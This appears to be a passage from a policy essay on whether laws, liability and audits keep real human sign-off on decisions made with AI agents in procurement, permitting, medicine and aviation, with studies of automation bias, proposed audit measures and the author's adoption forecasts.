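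A Singapore case shows how hard such a test is to apply to software. In 2017, after a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that Quoine had broken its contract. Nobody knew about the trades as they happened, so the court asked what the programmer had known when writing the program. That question has no obvious answer if an AI agent worked out the price by itself.

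These laws remove one obstacle to the handover that the competition view predicts. They also make a company pay for its agent's mistakes, so it has a reason to keep a check on large contracts. The UN text does not override other rules, and a party that breaks a procurement law cannot excuse itself merely by saying it used an automated system.

### The officer who signs for the government

Under *FAR Overhaul*, the US federal government's rewritten procurement regulation, "only contracting officers may sign, administer, or terminate contracts" on the government's behalf. Before signing, the officer must ensure that the contract meets every legal requirement and that the money is available. The officer should also take advice from specialists where appropriate, and has wide latitude to exercise business judgement.

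If a government employee without this authority promises to buy something, the promise does not bind the government. A senior official may ratify it later, but only if the government has already received a benefit, the price is fair and several other conditions hold. A deal that an AI agent closed alone would presumably be no more binding. The supplier would then bear the risk that the deal was unauthorized, which falls on a private buyer under ordinary contract law, so it has good reason to ask for the officer's signature.

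Another part of *FAR Overhaul* lists inherently governmental functions, which agencies may not contract out. They include awarding contracts, voting on the boards that select suppliers, and approving federal licences and inspections. The ban applies to contractors and does not mention software that an agency runs itself. A court might well decide that software cannot perform these functions either, because a 1998 statute defines them as ones that federal employees must perform. The regulation also lets an agency authorise a contractor to buy supplies "at prices within specified ranges", which is much like the fourth level of handover. An agency could argue that an AI agent should have the same freedom.

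The rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) began with an executive order in April 2025. It still requires the contracting officer's signature but is loosening some of the approvals above it. Under a proposed rule, contracting officers at the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard could themselves approve awards without competition up to $10 million, compared with $900,000 at other agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. Whether the officer reads the file matters more if that officer's approval replaces a chain of approvals.

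### Engineers, executives and medicine batches

The engineer who seals the drawings for the factory's battery has a more explicit duty to read them. In New York, it is professional misconduct to seal documents that were not "performed by, or thoroughly reviewed by, the licensee". An engineer who seals work by someone outside their supervision must also write a thorough evaluation of the work and keep it for at least six years. If the state applied this rule to AI designs, an inspector could ask for the evaluation and see whether the engineer had engaged with the calculations.

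The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of companies listed in the United States to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that "the signing officer has reviewed the report" and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood. They are also responsible for the company's internal controls. An officer who wilfully signs a false certificate can face up to 20 years in prison. Nobody expects a chief executive to read every invoice, so many companies ask the managers below to certify their own parts of the accounts. A purchasing director who oversees AI agents could similarly be responsible for a system of checks, not for each order.

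In the European Union, a medicine maker needs a Qualified Person, usually a pharmacist or scientist with specified training and experience. This person must certify that each batch complies with the law and the terms of the medicine's approval before it goes on sale. The EU's manufacturing guidelines require release software to allow "only Qualified Persons to certify the release of the batches" and to record who did so. AI can compare a batch's test results with the limits or look for unusual patterns. In July 2025, the European Commission published draft guidelines that would keep generative AI out of manufacturing tasks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For less critical uses, someone with adequate training, not necessarily a Qualified Person, would have to make sure the output was suitable.

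### Decisions that German law lets a machine make

In Germany, whether a person must decide depends on the kind of decision. The Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automated official decision only if a specific legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither "Ermessen" (discretion) nor "Beurteilungsspielraum" (room for judgement in applying a legal term). Bakersfield's solar permits might qualify because their conditions are fixed, but a town board's decision on the factory's battery would not. Even when an official must decide, AI may still sort files and draft the text.

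The German government's 2025 modernisation agenda includes a legal basis for fully automated decisions, according to the industry association Bitkom. Austria requires a person to approve each official decision, but a draft law published by its Parliament would create a legal basis for fully automated ones.

Germany may also remove people from some permit decisions without using AI. According to the Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), the federal government and the states plan to make deemed approval the rule instead of the exception. Under deemed approval, an application succeeds if the authority does not decide in time. The interior ministry aimed to bring a bill to the cabinet by the end of 2026. Suppose an office can decide 60 applications before the deadline and AI helps applicants submit 100. If the office neither hires nor extends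 deadlines, the other 40 would succeed without anyone judging them, although the law would still name an official for every case.

| Named person | What AI may do beneath the signature | Change in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US contracting officer | Compare bids and draft the award | Signature kept, with fewer approvals above it proposed |
| Licensed engineer in New York | Prepare drawings and calculations for review | None known |
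| Chief executive and finance chief | Draft the accounts and test the controls | Signature kept, though President Trump called for fewer reports a year |
| Qualified Person in the EU | Analyse batch data | Tighter limits on AI proposed |
| German official | Draft any decision, and make a fixed-rule decision where a law allows it | Wider automation and deemed approval planned |

So far, governments have mostly sped up the process around these signatures and kept the signatures themselves, which counts against the view that competition will remove the people. Whether the people who sign still have a real role in the decision depends on what they check before signing.

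### From 12 minutes to 14 seconds

A reviewer who works eight hours without a break has

time per item = 8 hours / number of items

A reviewer who has eight hours to check 40 documents can spend 12 minutes on each, enough to read about 2,900 words at 240 words a minute. If there are 2,000 documents, the reviewer has 14.4 seconds for each, enough to read about 58 words. Spending 12 minutes on each of the 2,000 would take 400 hours, or 50 reviewers working eight hours each.

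ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software picked out claims where the test did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report and described the process as a routine way to check billing codes. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified clinician to make any decision that a treatment is medically unnecessary, and has barred insurers from leaving it to AI alone. The law doesn't set a minimum time for the decision.

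Before the Cigna case, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, many of which stated that he had personal knowledge of the facts. In a 160-hour month, he would have had less than a minute for each. After similar practices came to light at other lenders, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed in 2012 to a settlement worth about $25 billion. Neither case involved an AI agent, so reviewers can start signing without checking wherever documents become easy to produce.

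The closest case in procurement is still an allegation. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) reports that Trax, which lost the contract, claims in a lawsuit that an AI tool invented a weakness in its bid and that nobody on the evaluation board checked it. The company says the Army has conceded that the record does not support the weakness. The winning bid was $29.4 million higher than Trax's. An earlier protest failed in May, but Bloomberg Tax's *Southwest Range Keeps $449 Million Army Missile Testing Award* (2026) says that decision was based on an alleged conflict of interest, so it probably did not settle how the Army used AI.

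### What happens when the software is wrong

In 2022, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies require. He also thought the policies made matters worse by helping agencies justify using faulty software. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and then to submit their plans to public review.

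Much of the evidence available to Green came from experiments on older software. In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had volunteers monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Those without a computer aid noticed 97 percent of the important events, while those with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59 percent of the events it failed to report.

Professionals make similar mistakes. In a 2023 experiment led by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Highly experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

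Training people to use AI doesn't fully prevent them from following its bad advice. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The half who received deliberately wrong advice on three of the cases scored 73 percent overall, compared with 85 percent for those whose advice had no planted errors. The trial was small, but the doctors knew that chatbots make mistakes and were free to consult other sources.

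The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A buyer who can approve an order with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it has the same kind of incentive to let a mistake through.

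Even an attentive reviewer can let through the fault the rule was meant to prevent. The European Commission's research centre ran an experiment on hiring and lending with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. They followed a discriminatory AI's advice just as often as they followed advice from an AI designed to be fair. Each piece of advice may have looked reasonable by itself, since discrimination shows up mainly as a pattern across many decisions.

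These experiments contained many more errors than a good agent would make. That could exaggerate the harm, but it could also overstate how well reviewers catch errors. In a laboratory search task, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. If an agent makes one serious mistake in 500 orders, its reviewer will expect to find nothing and may stop checking carefully.

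### Reviewers who did notice

People do not always follow software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2018 study which found that Kentucky judges changed their decisions when a risk tool was introduced, then drifted back to their old habits. The judges showed some independence, but this does not show that they departed from the tool in the right cases.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides better evidence. Its child welfare staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Nobody told staff which scores were wrong, but Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that they were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

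The staff had spoken to the person who made the report and could look up the family's records, so they had their own evidence to compare with the score. This may be the most important difference from Cigna's doctors, who signed without opening the patient's file. An engineer who has visited the factory's yard can notice that a drawing puts the battery too close to a door, while someone who sees only the agent's summary can't, however long they spend on it.

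Reviewers may lose the skills they need to use that evidence. At four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The 2025 study was not randomised, and patients or workloads may have changed, but it supports Mitchell and colleagues' worry that people get worse at work they have partly handed over.

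### Ways to keep the check real

A firm with 2,000 orders a day does not need anyone to read them all. One reviewer could spend 12 minutes on each of 40 randomly chosen orders. If the agent makes the same mistake in 5 percent of orders, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

By the end of the second day it is about 98 percent. Because the sample would still miss most one-off dangers, the firm would also have to send certain kinds of order to a person every time, such as orders for flammable goods or orders worth more than $100,000.

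Audits can also change behaviour before they find anything. The economist Benjamin Olken tested this in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4 percent to 100 percent reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Approvers who know that someone will re-examine a sample of their decisions should also read more carefully. An AI agent will respond to the prospect of review only if its developers or instructions make it do so.

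A second AI system can read everything, but it may miss the same faults as the buyer's agent. If each misses 10 percent of faults, 1 percent get past both when their errors are independent, and 10 percent when they miss the same ones. Current models' errors seem to be far from independent. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of tests. A firm would do better to combine an AI checker with fixed rules, such as a stock list, and with someone who has seen the goods.

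Adding a second person helps less than one might expect. In another simulated flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues, pairs missed about as many events as people working alone. Amazon's peer review for access to live systems, introduced after an outage, might have the same problem if each engineer assumes that the other has looked. Screen design can help. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on a research assistant with compulsory human checkpoints, cites experiments in which people relied less on AI when the software made them think before accepting its answer. They also liked that software less, so a company that chooses its tools by user ratings may pass over software that reduces reliance on AI.

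Liability works best when the signatory expects someone to examine the decision. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer mistakes with an automated aid if they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. But American lawyers answer personally for the court documents they sign, and many have filed documents citing cases that AI invented. The threat of a penalty evidently does not make every lawyer check the citations, but the failures become public because the opposing lawyer has every reason to look up the cases.

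Losing bidders play a similar adversarial role in federal contracting. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) describes a January ruling that stopped an Army order because the evaluation explained too little for a court to review. In a case summarised in PubKGroup's *Courts, Boards, & GAO*, the Agriculture Department insisted that its contracting officer had "extensively exercised independent judgment". The government's audit office upheld a bidder's protest because nothing in the record showed that the officer had compared the bids' actual merits.

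Requiring written reasons makes it harder for an officer to approve a decision without checking it, although AI can write the reasons too. The losing bidder therefore needs to see what the software produced and what the officer changed. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* describes a planned evaluation tool that would not save its reports. Without them, a bidder could hardly prove that a weakness cited in its proposal came from the software, and an auditor could not tell whether the officer had corrected anything.

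### What an auditor should measure

Refusal rates reveal little when most of an agent's proposals are good. The same is true of agreement rates, which the parole experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) uses to measure automation bias. An auditor should separate correct recommendations from wrong ones and collect at least the following:

1. **Errors caught.** The auditor plants realistic mistakes among the agent's proposals and removes them before they can take effect. If reviewers catch 70 of 100, the true rate is probably between about 60 and 80 percent. Minor and dangerous mistakes need separate figures.
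2. **Time and material.** Approval records show how long each document was open and whether the reviewer looked at anything beyond the summary. Two minutes may be enough for a filter order but not for a 90-page battery contract.
3. **Judgement without the AI.** For a random sample, reviewers decide before they see the recommendation. Albania's procurement committees could score some bids this way before seeing Diella's ranking. If their scores move towards the AI's whenever they see it first, including when it is wrong, the ranking is deciding more than the committee.
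4. **Change over time.** A reviewer may be alert in the first week and bored in the sixth month. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses how to design studies of people who use the same algorithm again and again. The auditor should repeat the planted-error test every few months with the same staff.
5. **What happens after a refusal.** If a manager overrules most refusals, or marks reviewers down for working slowly, the power to refuse exists only on paper.

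Airport security has long used planted errors. Software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, which gives screeners practice and keeps them expecting to find something. These planted images have not been enough by themselves. In 2015, American news organisations reported that undercover testers had got fake weapons or explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The auditor should also run tests that resemble a real failure from start to finish, such as a false supplier with a plausible website and a complete set of certificates.

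The main results fit into one estimate:

share of serious errors stopped = o × c × r

Here o is the share of documents that the signatory properly opens, c is the share of serious errors they catch in those documents, and r is the share of their refusals that stand. Suppose an engineer opens 60 percent of the designs, catches half the serious errors in them, and has 90 percent of their refusals upheld. The engineer stops 27 percent of the serious errors, although the records show a seal on every drawing. The auditor should compare the errors the engineer stops with those that automatic checks already stop. If they are nearly the same, the engineer adds little protection. If the engineer catches dangerous designs that the automatic checks pass, even 27 percent may be worth the delay.

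## Which sectors are likely to keep people

Airlines still put two pilots in every large passenger jet, although the autopilot does most of the flying. An Airbus A350 has taxied, taken off and landed by itself while its two pilots kept their hands near the controls, according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*. Pharmacists have also kept their jobs alongside capable machines, but flight engineers lost theirs. These cases help predict which decisions in procurement, permitting and deployment will stay with people.

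### Why airliners still have two pilots

European rules require two pilots on any jet that carries passengers commercially. Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), uses interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments to assess whether this would be as safe as flying with two alert pilots.

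In one simulated emergency, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the mistake went uncorrected until the other pilot returned to the cockpit. A second pilot takes about 90 seconds, on average, to notice that a colleague is incapacitated. Cameras and heart monitors detect incapacitation less reliably, especially if the pilot is confused but still conscious. A pilot who has just woken up may need up to 35 minutes to think clearly again.

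Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equal level of safety with a lone pilot. They did not show that the plan is dangerous, partly because the manufacturers had not given them details of the systems that would support the pilot. But in aviation, whoever wants to remove a pilot has to prove that it is safe, whereas a company can usually stop approving its agent's purchases without proving anything to outsiders.

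The plan would also save little money, because airlines would have to pay for new systems and training while both pilots would still be on board. Rutten and colleagues expect no economic benefit unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots' working hours. Removing both pilots would save far more, about $35 billion a year according to a 2017 estimate by the bank UBS. But 54 percent of the roughly 8,000 people UBS surveyed said they were unlikely to board a plane without a pilot.

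EASA considers single-pilot airliners "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. It wants more research and new technology before it recommends any change, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). It is also working on requirements for AI in the cockpit (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026), so AI will probably assist two pilots before it replaces one.

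Pilots also have allies. In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation joined their campaign for two pilots on every flight, according to the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. Unions representing nearly 16.5 million transport workers had voted in 2024 to oppose smaller crews, and corporate buyers have no campaign on that scale. The unions have jobs to protect, but their argument that two pilots check each other's work is consistent with the simulator evidence.

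A regulator can also reinstate a staffing requirement it had waived. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets under special exemptions. In September 2026 it withdrew the exemptions, citing "widespread noncompliance" with their conditions (Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) reports that there had also been fatal accidents. Within a month, the FAA's head supported exploring another way to allow single-pilot flights (Daleo (2026), in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

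### The pharmacist who approved 38½ tablets

Machines are very good at counting and packing pills. When the University of California, San Francisco opened a robotic hospital pharmacy in 2011, it reported no errors in the first 350,000 doses. The hospital still needed pharmacists, because someone had to judge whether each prescription suited the patient, and US states generally reserve that judgement for a pharmacist.

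In 2013, a hospital doctor meant to order 160 milligrams of an antibiotic, or one tablet, for a 16-year-old boy. The software was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the boy weighed 38.6 kilograms, so the order came to 38½ tablets. The doctor dismissed the software's warnings, which were often false alarms, and so did the pharmacist, who had the training, duty and power to stop the order. A robot packed the tablets as ordered and a nurse gave them to the boy, who had a seizure but survived.

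Some US states have since split the pharmacist's check in two. A trained technician may confirm that the right pills are in the package, while a pharmacist still judges the prescription. Seattle's proposal to use CivCheck only for completeness checks would divide permit work in much the same way.

### The flight engineer, who did not survive

Many airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems. From the late 1940s, US rules required one on any airliner above 80,000 pounds. Regulators dropped the weight rule in the mid-1960s and began to judge each design by the crew's workload. Boeing designed the 737 for two pilots, but United Airlines flew it with three into the early 1980s because of its agreements with the pilots' union.

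In 1981, a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets, and the union had agreed to accept its finding. Airlines kept flight engineers on their older aircraft until they retired the planes, in some cases decades later.

Flight engineers had a strong union, and a mistake in their work could kill everyone on board. They still lost their place in the cockpit because manufacturers had automated most of what they did and an independent inquiry found that they added too little safety. Two pilots also remained to check each other, and removing one of them would end that check. Similarly, in a company where a buyer, a manager and a finance director all approve a contract, competition will probably remove one or two of them long before it removes the last.

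### Eight kinds of decision

Regulators have a reason to require a person where harm would be irreversible, and an organised profession makes such a rule hard to repeal. Public trust matters most when customers can see who is in charge, as airline passengers can. It matters less for a factory's order of air filters, because few people know or care who approved it.

The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 insurers will do more than regulators to shape how companies control AI. An insurer might demand a human approver, but it might equally accept spending limits and automatic tests instead if those prevent more losses.

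The table rates eight kinds of decision on these pressures. The ratings are the author's judgements from the evidence on each sector.

| Decision | Cost of delay | Who bears most of the loss | Can someone undo it? | Legal duty for a person to decide | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small purchases | Low, but large relative to the order | The buyer | Usually | Rarely any | Rare |
| Strategic contracts | Medium to high | The buyer, sometimes its customers | At a high price | Mostly company rules | Occasional |
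| Public tender awards | Medium | Taxpayers and losing bidders | Sometimes, before work starts | Strong | Common on large awards |
| Standard building permits | Medium, for the applicant | The owner and neighbours | Mostly, after an inspection | Varies by place | Rare |
| Contested infrastructure permits | Very high, for the developer | Residents and the environment | Hardly, after construction | Strong | Very likely |
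| Drug approval | High, for the company and patients | Patients | The approval, but not the harm | Strong | Likely if patients suffer harm |
| Reactor licensing | High, for the developer | The operator and people nearby | Hardly, after an accident | Strong | Likely if opponents organise |
| Software release | Low to very high | The company and its users | Usually, within minutes | Rarely any | Rare, except after major failures |

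Adding up these ratings would be misleading, because even a very high cost of delay cannot offset a legal duty. If the law reserves a decision for an official, an agency cannot hand it to an AI agent. In such cases, the cost of delay matters mainly because it gives developers a reason to lobby for a different law.

### What forecasters have predicted

In the best-known forecast for purchasing, Gartner (2025) predicted that AI agents would act as intermediaries in 90 percent of buying between businesses by 2028, handling more than $15 trillion. An agent that finds three suppliers and leaves the choice to a buyer could count as an intermediary, so the forecast could come true without any company handing a decision to an agent.

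Predictions from June 2025 bear more directly on agents' authority. Gartner (2025) expected agents to make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024. It also expected companies to cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. Both could happen, since a company might cancel four of its ten agent projects and let the other six run autonomously.

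Later evidence on cancellations is hard to compare with that forecast. More than half of firms have abandoned AI projects over unclear goals, according to Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*. But that counts firms, whereas Gartner's forecast counts projects. If every firm ran ten projects and each project had only a 7 percent chance of cancellation, the share of firms with at least one cancelled project would be

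1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52 percent

Gartner's earlier forecasts have a mixed record. In 2024 it predicted that companies would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after the trial stage by the end of 2025. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global, the average organisation had scrapped 46 percent of its trials, so the forecast was about right or too low. In 2011, Gartner predicted that by 2020 customers would manage 85 percent of their relationship with a company without dealing with a person. Nobody can properly score that forecast, because there is no standard way to measure a share of a relationship.

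Its forecasts can also change quickly. In June 2025, Gartner expected a third of business applications to include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later, Gartner (2025) expected 40 percent to include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026. The second forecast is higher and for a much earlier date, though the definitions may differ. Software companies can make it come true by adding agents to their products, even if customers don't let those agents act.

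Gartner's surveys of buyers are more useful here than its predictions. In spring 2026 it surveyed 213 procurement executives at organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Only 18 percent had fully defined when AI may act alone and when a person must approve (Gibson (2026), in *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement*). A Gartner analyst expects agents' abilities to "outrun procurement's ability to use them". Gartner also found that 63 percent of senior procurement leaders expected AI to improve performance significantly within three years, but only 25 percent had redesigned jobs because of it (Gibson (2026), in *Chief procurement officers stalling on required AI role redesign*).

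Disappointment could slow adoption further. Only 3 percent of organisations say they have met their productivity and savings goals for AI, according to *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026). Gartner (2026) also predicts that employers will rehire 30 percent of the workers they replaced with AI by 2029, unless they plan better. Companies can evidently hand work to AI before it is ready, so adoption does not always lag behind what AI can do.

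### Why capability dates are not adoption dates

The dates by which forecasters expect AI to gain new capabilities have moved much closer. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised that estimate to about 75 percent. At 75 percent, a change forecast to take a year would take 16 months.

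The group nevertheless brought its dates forward. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

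Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher as, roughly, one so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. An AI company can reach that point without needing a decision from a town board, a supplier or a court. It also learns within days or weeks whether an experiment worked, while a manufacturer may wait years to learn whether its agent chose a reliable battery supplier.

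Suppose an agent better than any human buyer becomes available in December 2027. A software company takes three months to build it into a purchasing product, and a manufacturer takes nine more to connect it and agree on its limits. If a person then approves every contract for a trial year, the agent first signs contracts without approval in December 2029. For air filters, a three-month trial might be enough, so the agent could start signing alone in March 2029. A permit office would also have to wait for any necessary change in the law.

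Better AI could shorten some of these steps by connecting the software in days and interviewing experienced buyers to record what they know. A new company could also start with agents and have no old procedures to change. But AI cannot make a five-year warranty expire sooner, and a legislature may be slow to pass even a well-drafted bill.

### The author's estimates

The next table gives the author's estimates of the chance that organisations in the United States and the European Union make most decisions of each kind with no person deciding. "Most" means more than half by number, not by value. Decisions made by either AI agents or fixed-rule software count. A decision does not count if someone has to approve it, even if that person never reads the file.

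The last two columns show how much the 2031 estimate depends on AI progress. "Fast" means that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2028. The author gives this an even chance, which is slightly more cautious than the middle of the range from Lifland and colleagues, because the group's earlier scenario ran ahead of events. The 2031 estimate is therefore the average of the last two columns:

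P(2031) = 0.5 × P(if fast) + 0.5 × P(if slower)

| Decision | Present level of handover | End of 2028 | End of 2031 | 2031 if fast | 2031 if slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small purchases | 1 to 4 | 30% | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| Strategic contracts | 1 or 2 | 2% | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| Public tender awards | 1 or 2 | 1% | 5% | 9% | 1% |
| Standard building permits | Mostly 1 or 2, and 4 in a few places | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
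| Contested infrastructure permits | 1 or 2 | Under 1% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Drug approval | 1 or 2 | Under 1% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Reactor licensing | 1 | Under 1% | 1% | 2% | Under 1% |
| Software release | 1 to 4 | 60% | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Software release has the highest estimates because mistakes are usually easy to undo and few laws require an approver. Many companies would only have to stop requiring a person to review code before release. A disaster could delay this, but Amazon's 90-day measures suggest that many companies would restore human checks only temporarily. Banks and hospitals will probably keep their reviewers longer.

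The 2028 estimate for small purchases is much lower because few organisations are ready to let agents act alone. Even if the share with complete rules for AI doubled from 18 percent by then, it would still be a minority. The estimate is as high as 30 percent because the biggest companies place a disproportionate share of orders, and ordinary software already reorders some supplies.

Most companies could already let agents sign strategic contracts, but a reviewer costs very little compared with a mistake on a $50 million order. Competition from a rival that closes deals much faster could persuade them to drop the reviewer, which is why the estimate rises so much if AI advances fast. Even then, most boards would have only about three years to build a record of large contracts that turned out well.

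Thousands of local offices issue standard permits, each under its own codes. A state can speed up permitting by requiring every town to accept the same software, much as California required faster solar permits. The estimate covers only small, routine jobs such as solar panels, new roofs and copies of approved plans. It would be much lower for a house an architect designed from scratch.

Public tenders are likely to keep people mainly because of legal requirements. The author gives a 10 percent chance that enough governments will allow awards without an official by the end of 2031 and, if they do, a 50 percent chance that agencies will use that freedom for most awards, for a combined chance of 5 percent. Albania has announced such a change but has not made it.

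The estimated likelihood of removing people is lowest for contested permits, new drugs and reactors. This is partly because of the law, but also because regulators make few of these decisions, and the final decision takes little time compared with the analysis behind it. An agency could save thousands of hours by letting AI do the analysis, but almost none by removing the commissioners who vote. The commissioners may therefore stay but lose the staff who could tell them that the analysis is wrong.

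Tender committees are probably more likely than reactor regulators to remain in name only. The committees handle many similar contract awards, often with little technical help, whereas engineers and organised opponents spend years examining a reactor application.

The 2028 estimate for small purchases should roughly double if, by spring 2028, more than half of large companies have fully defined when AI may act alone. It should fall to about 10 percent if insurers start refusing to cover purchases that no person approved. The 2031 estimate for standard permits should rise to at least 50 percent if a large US state lets software approve individually designed houses before 2029, because other states would have a working example to copy.
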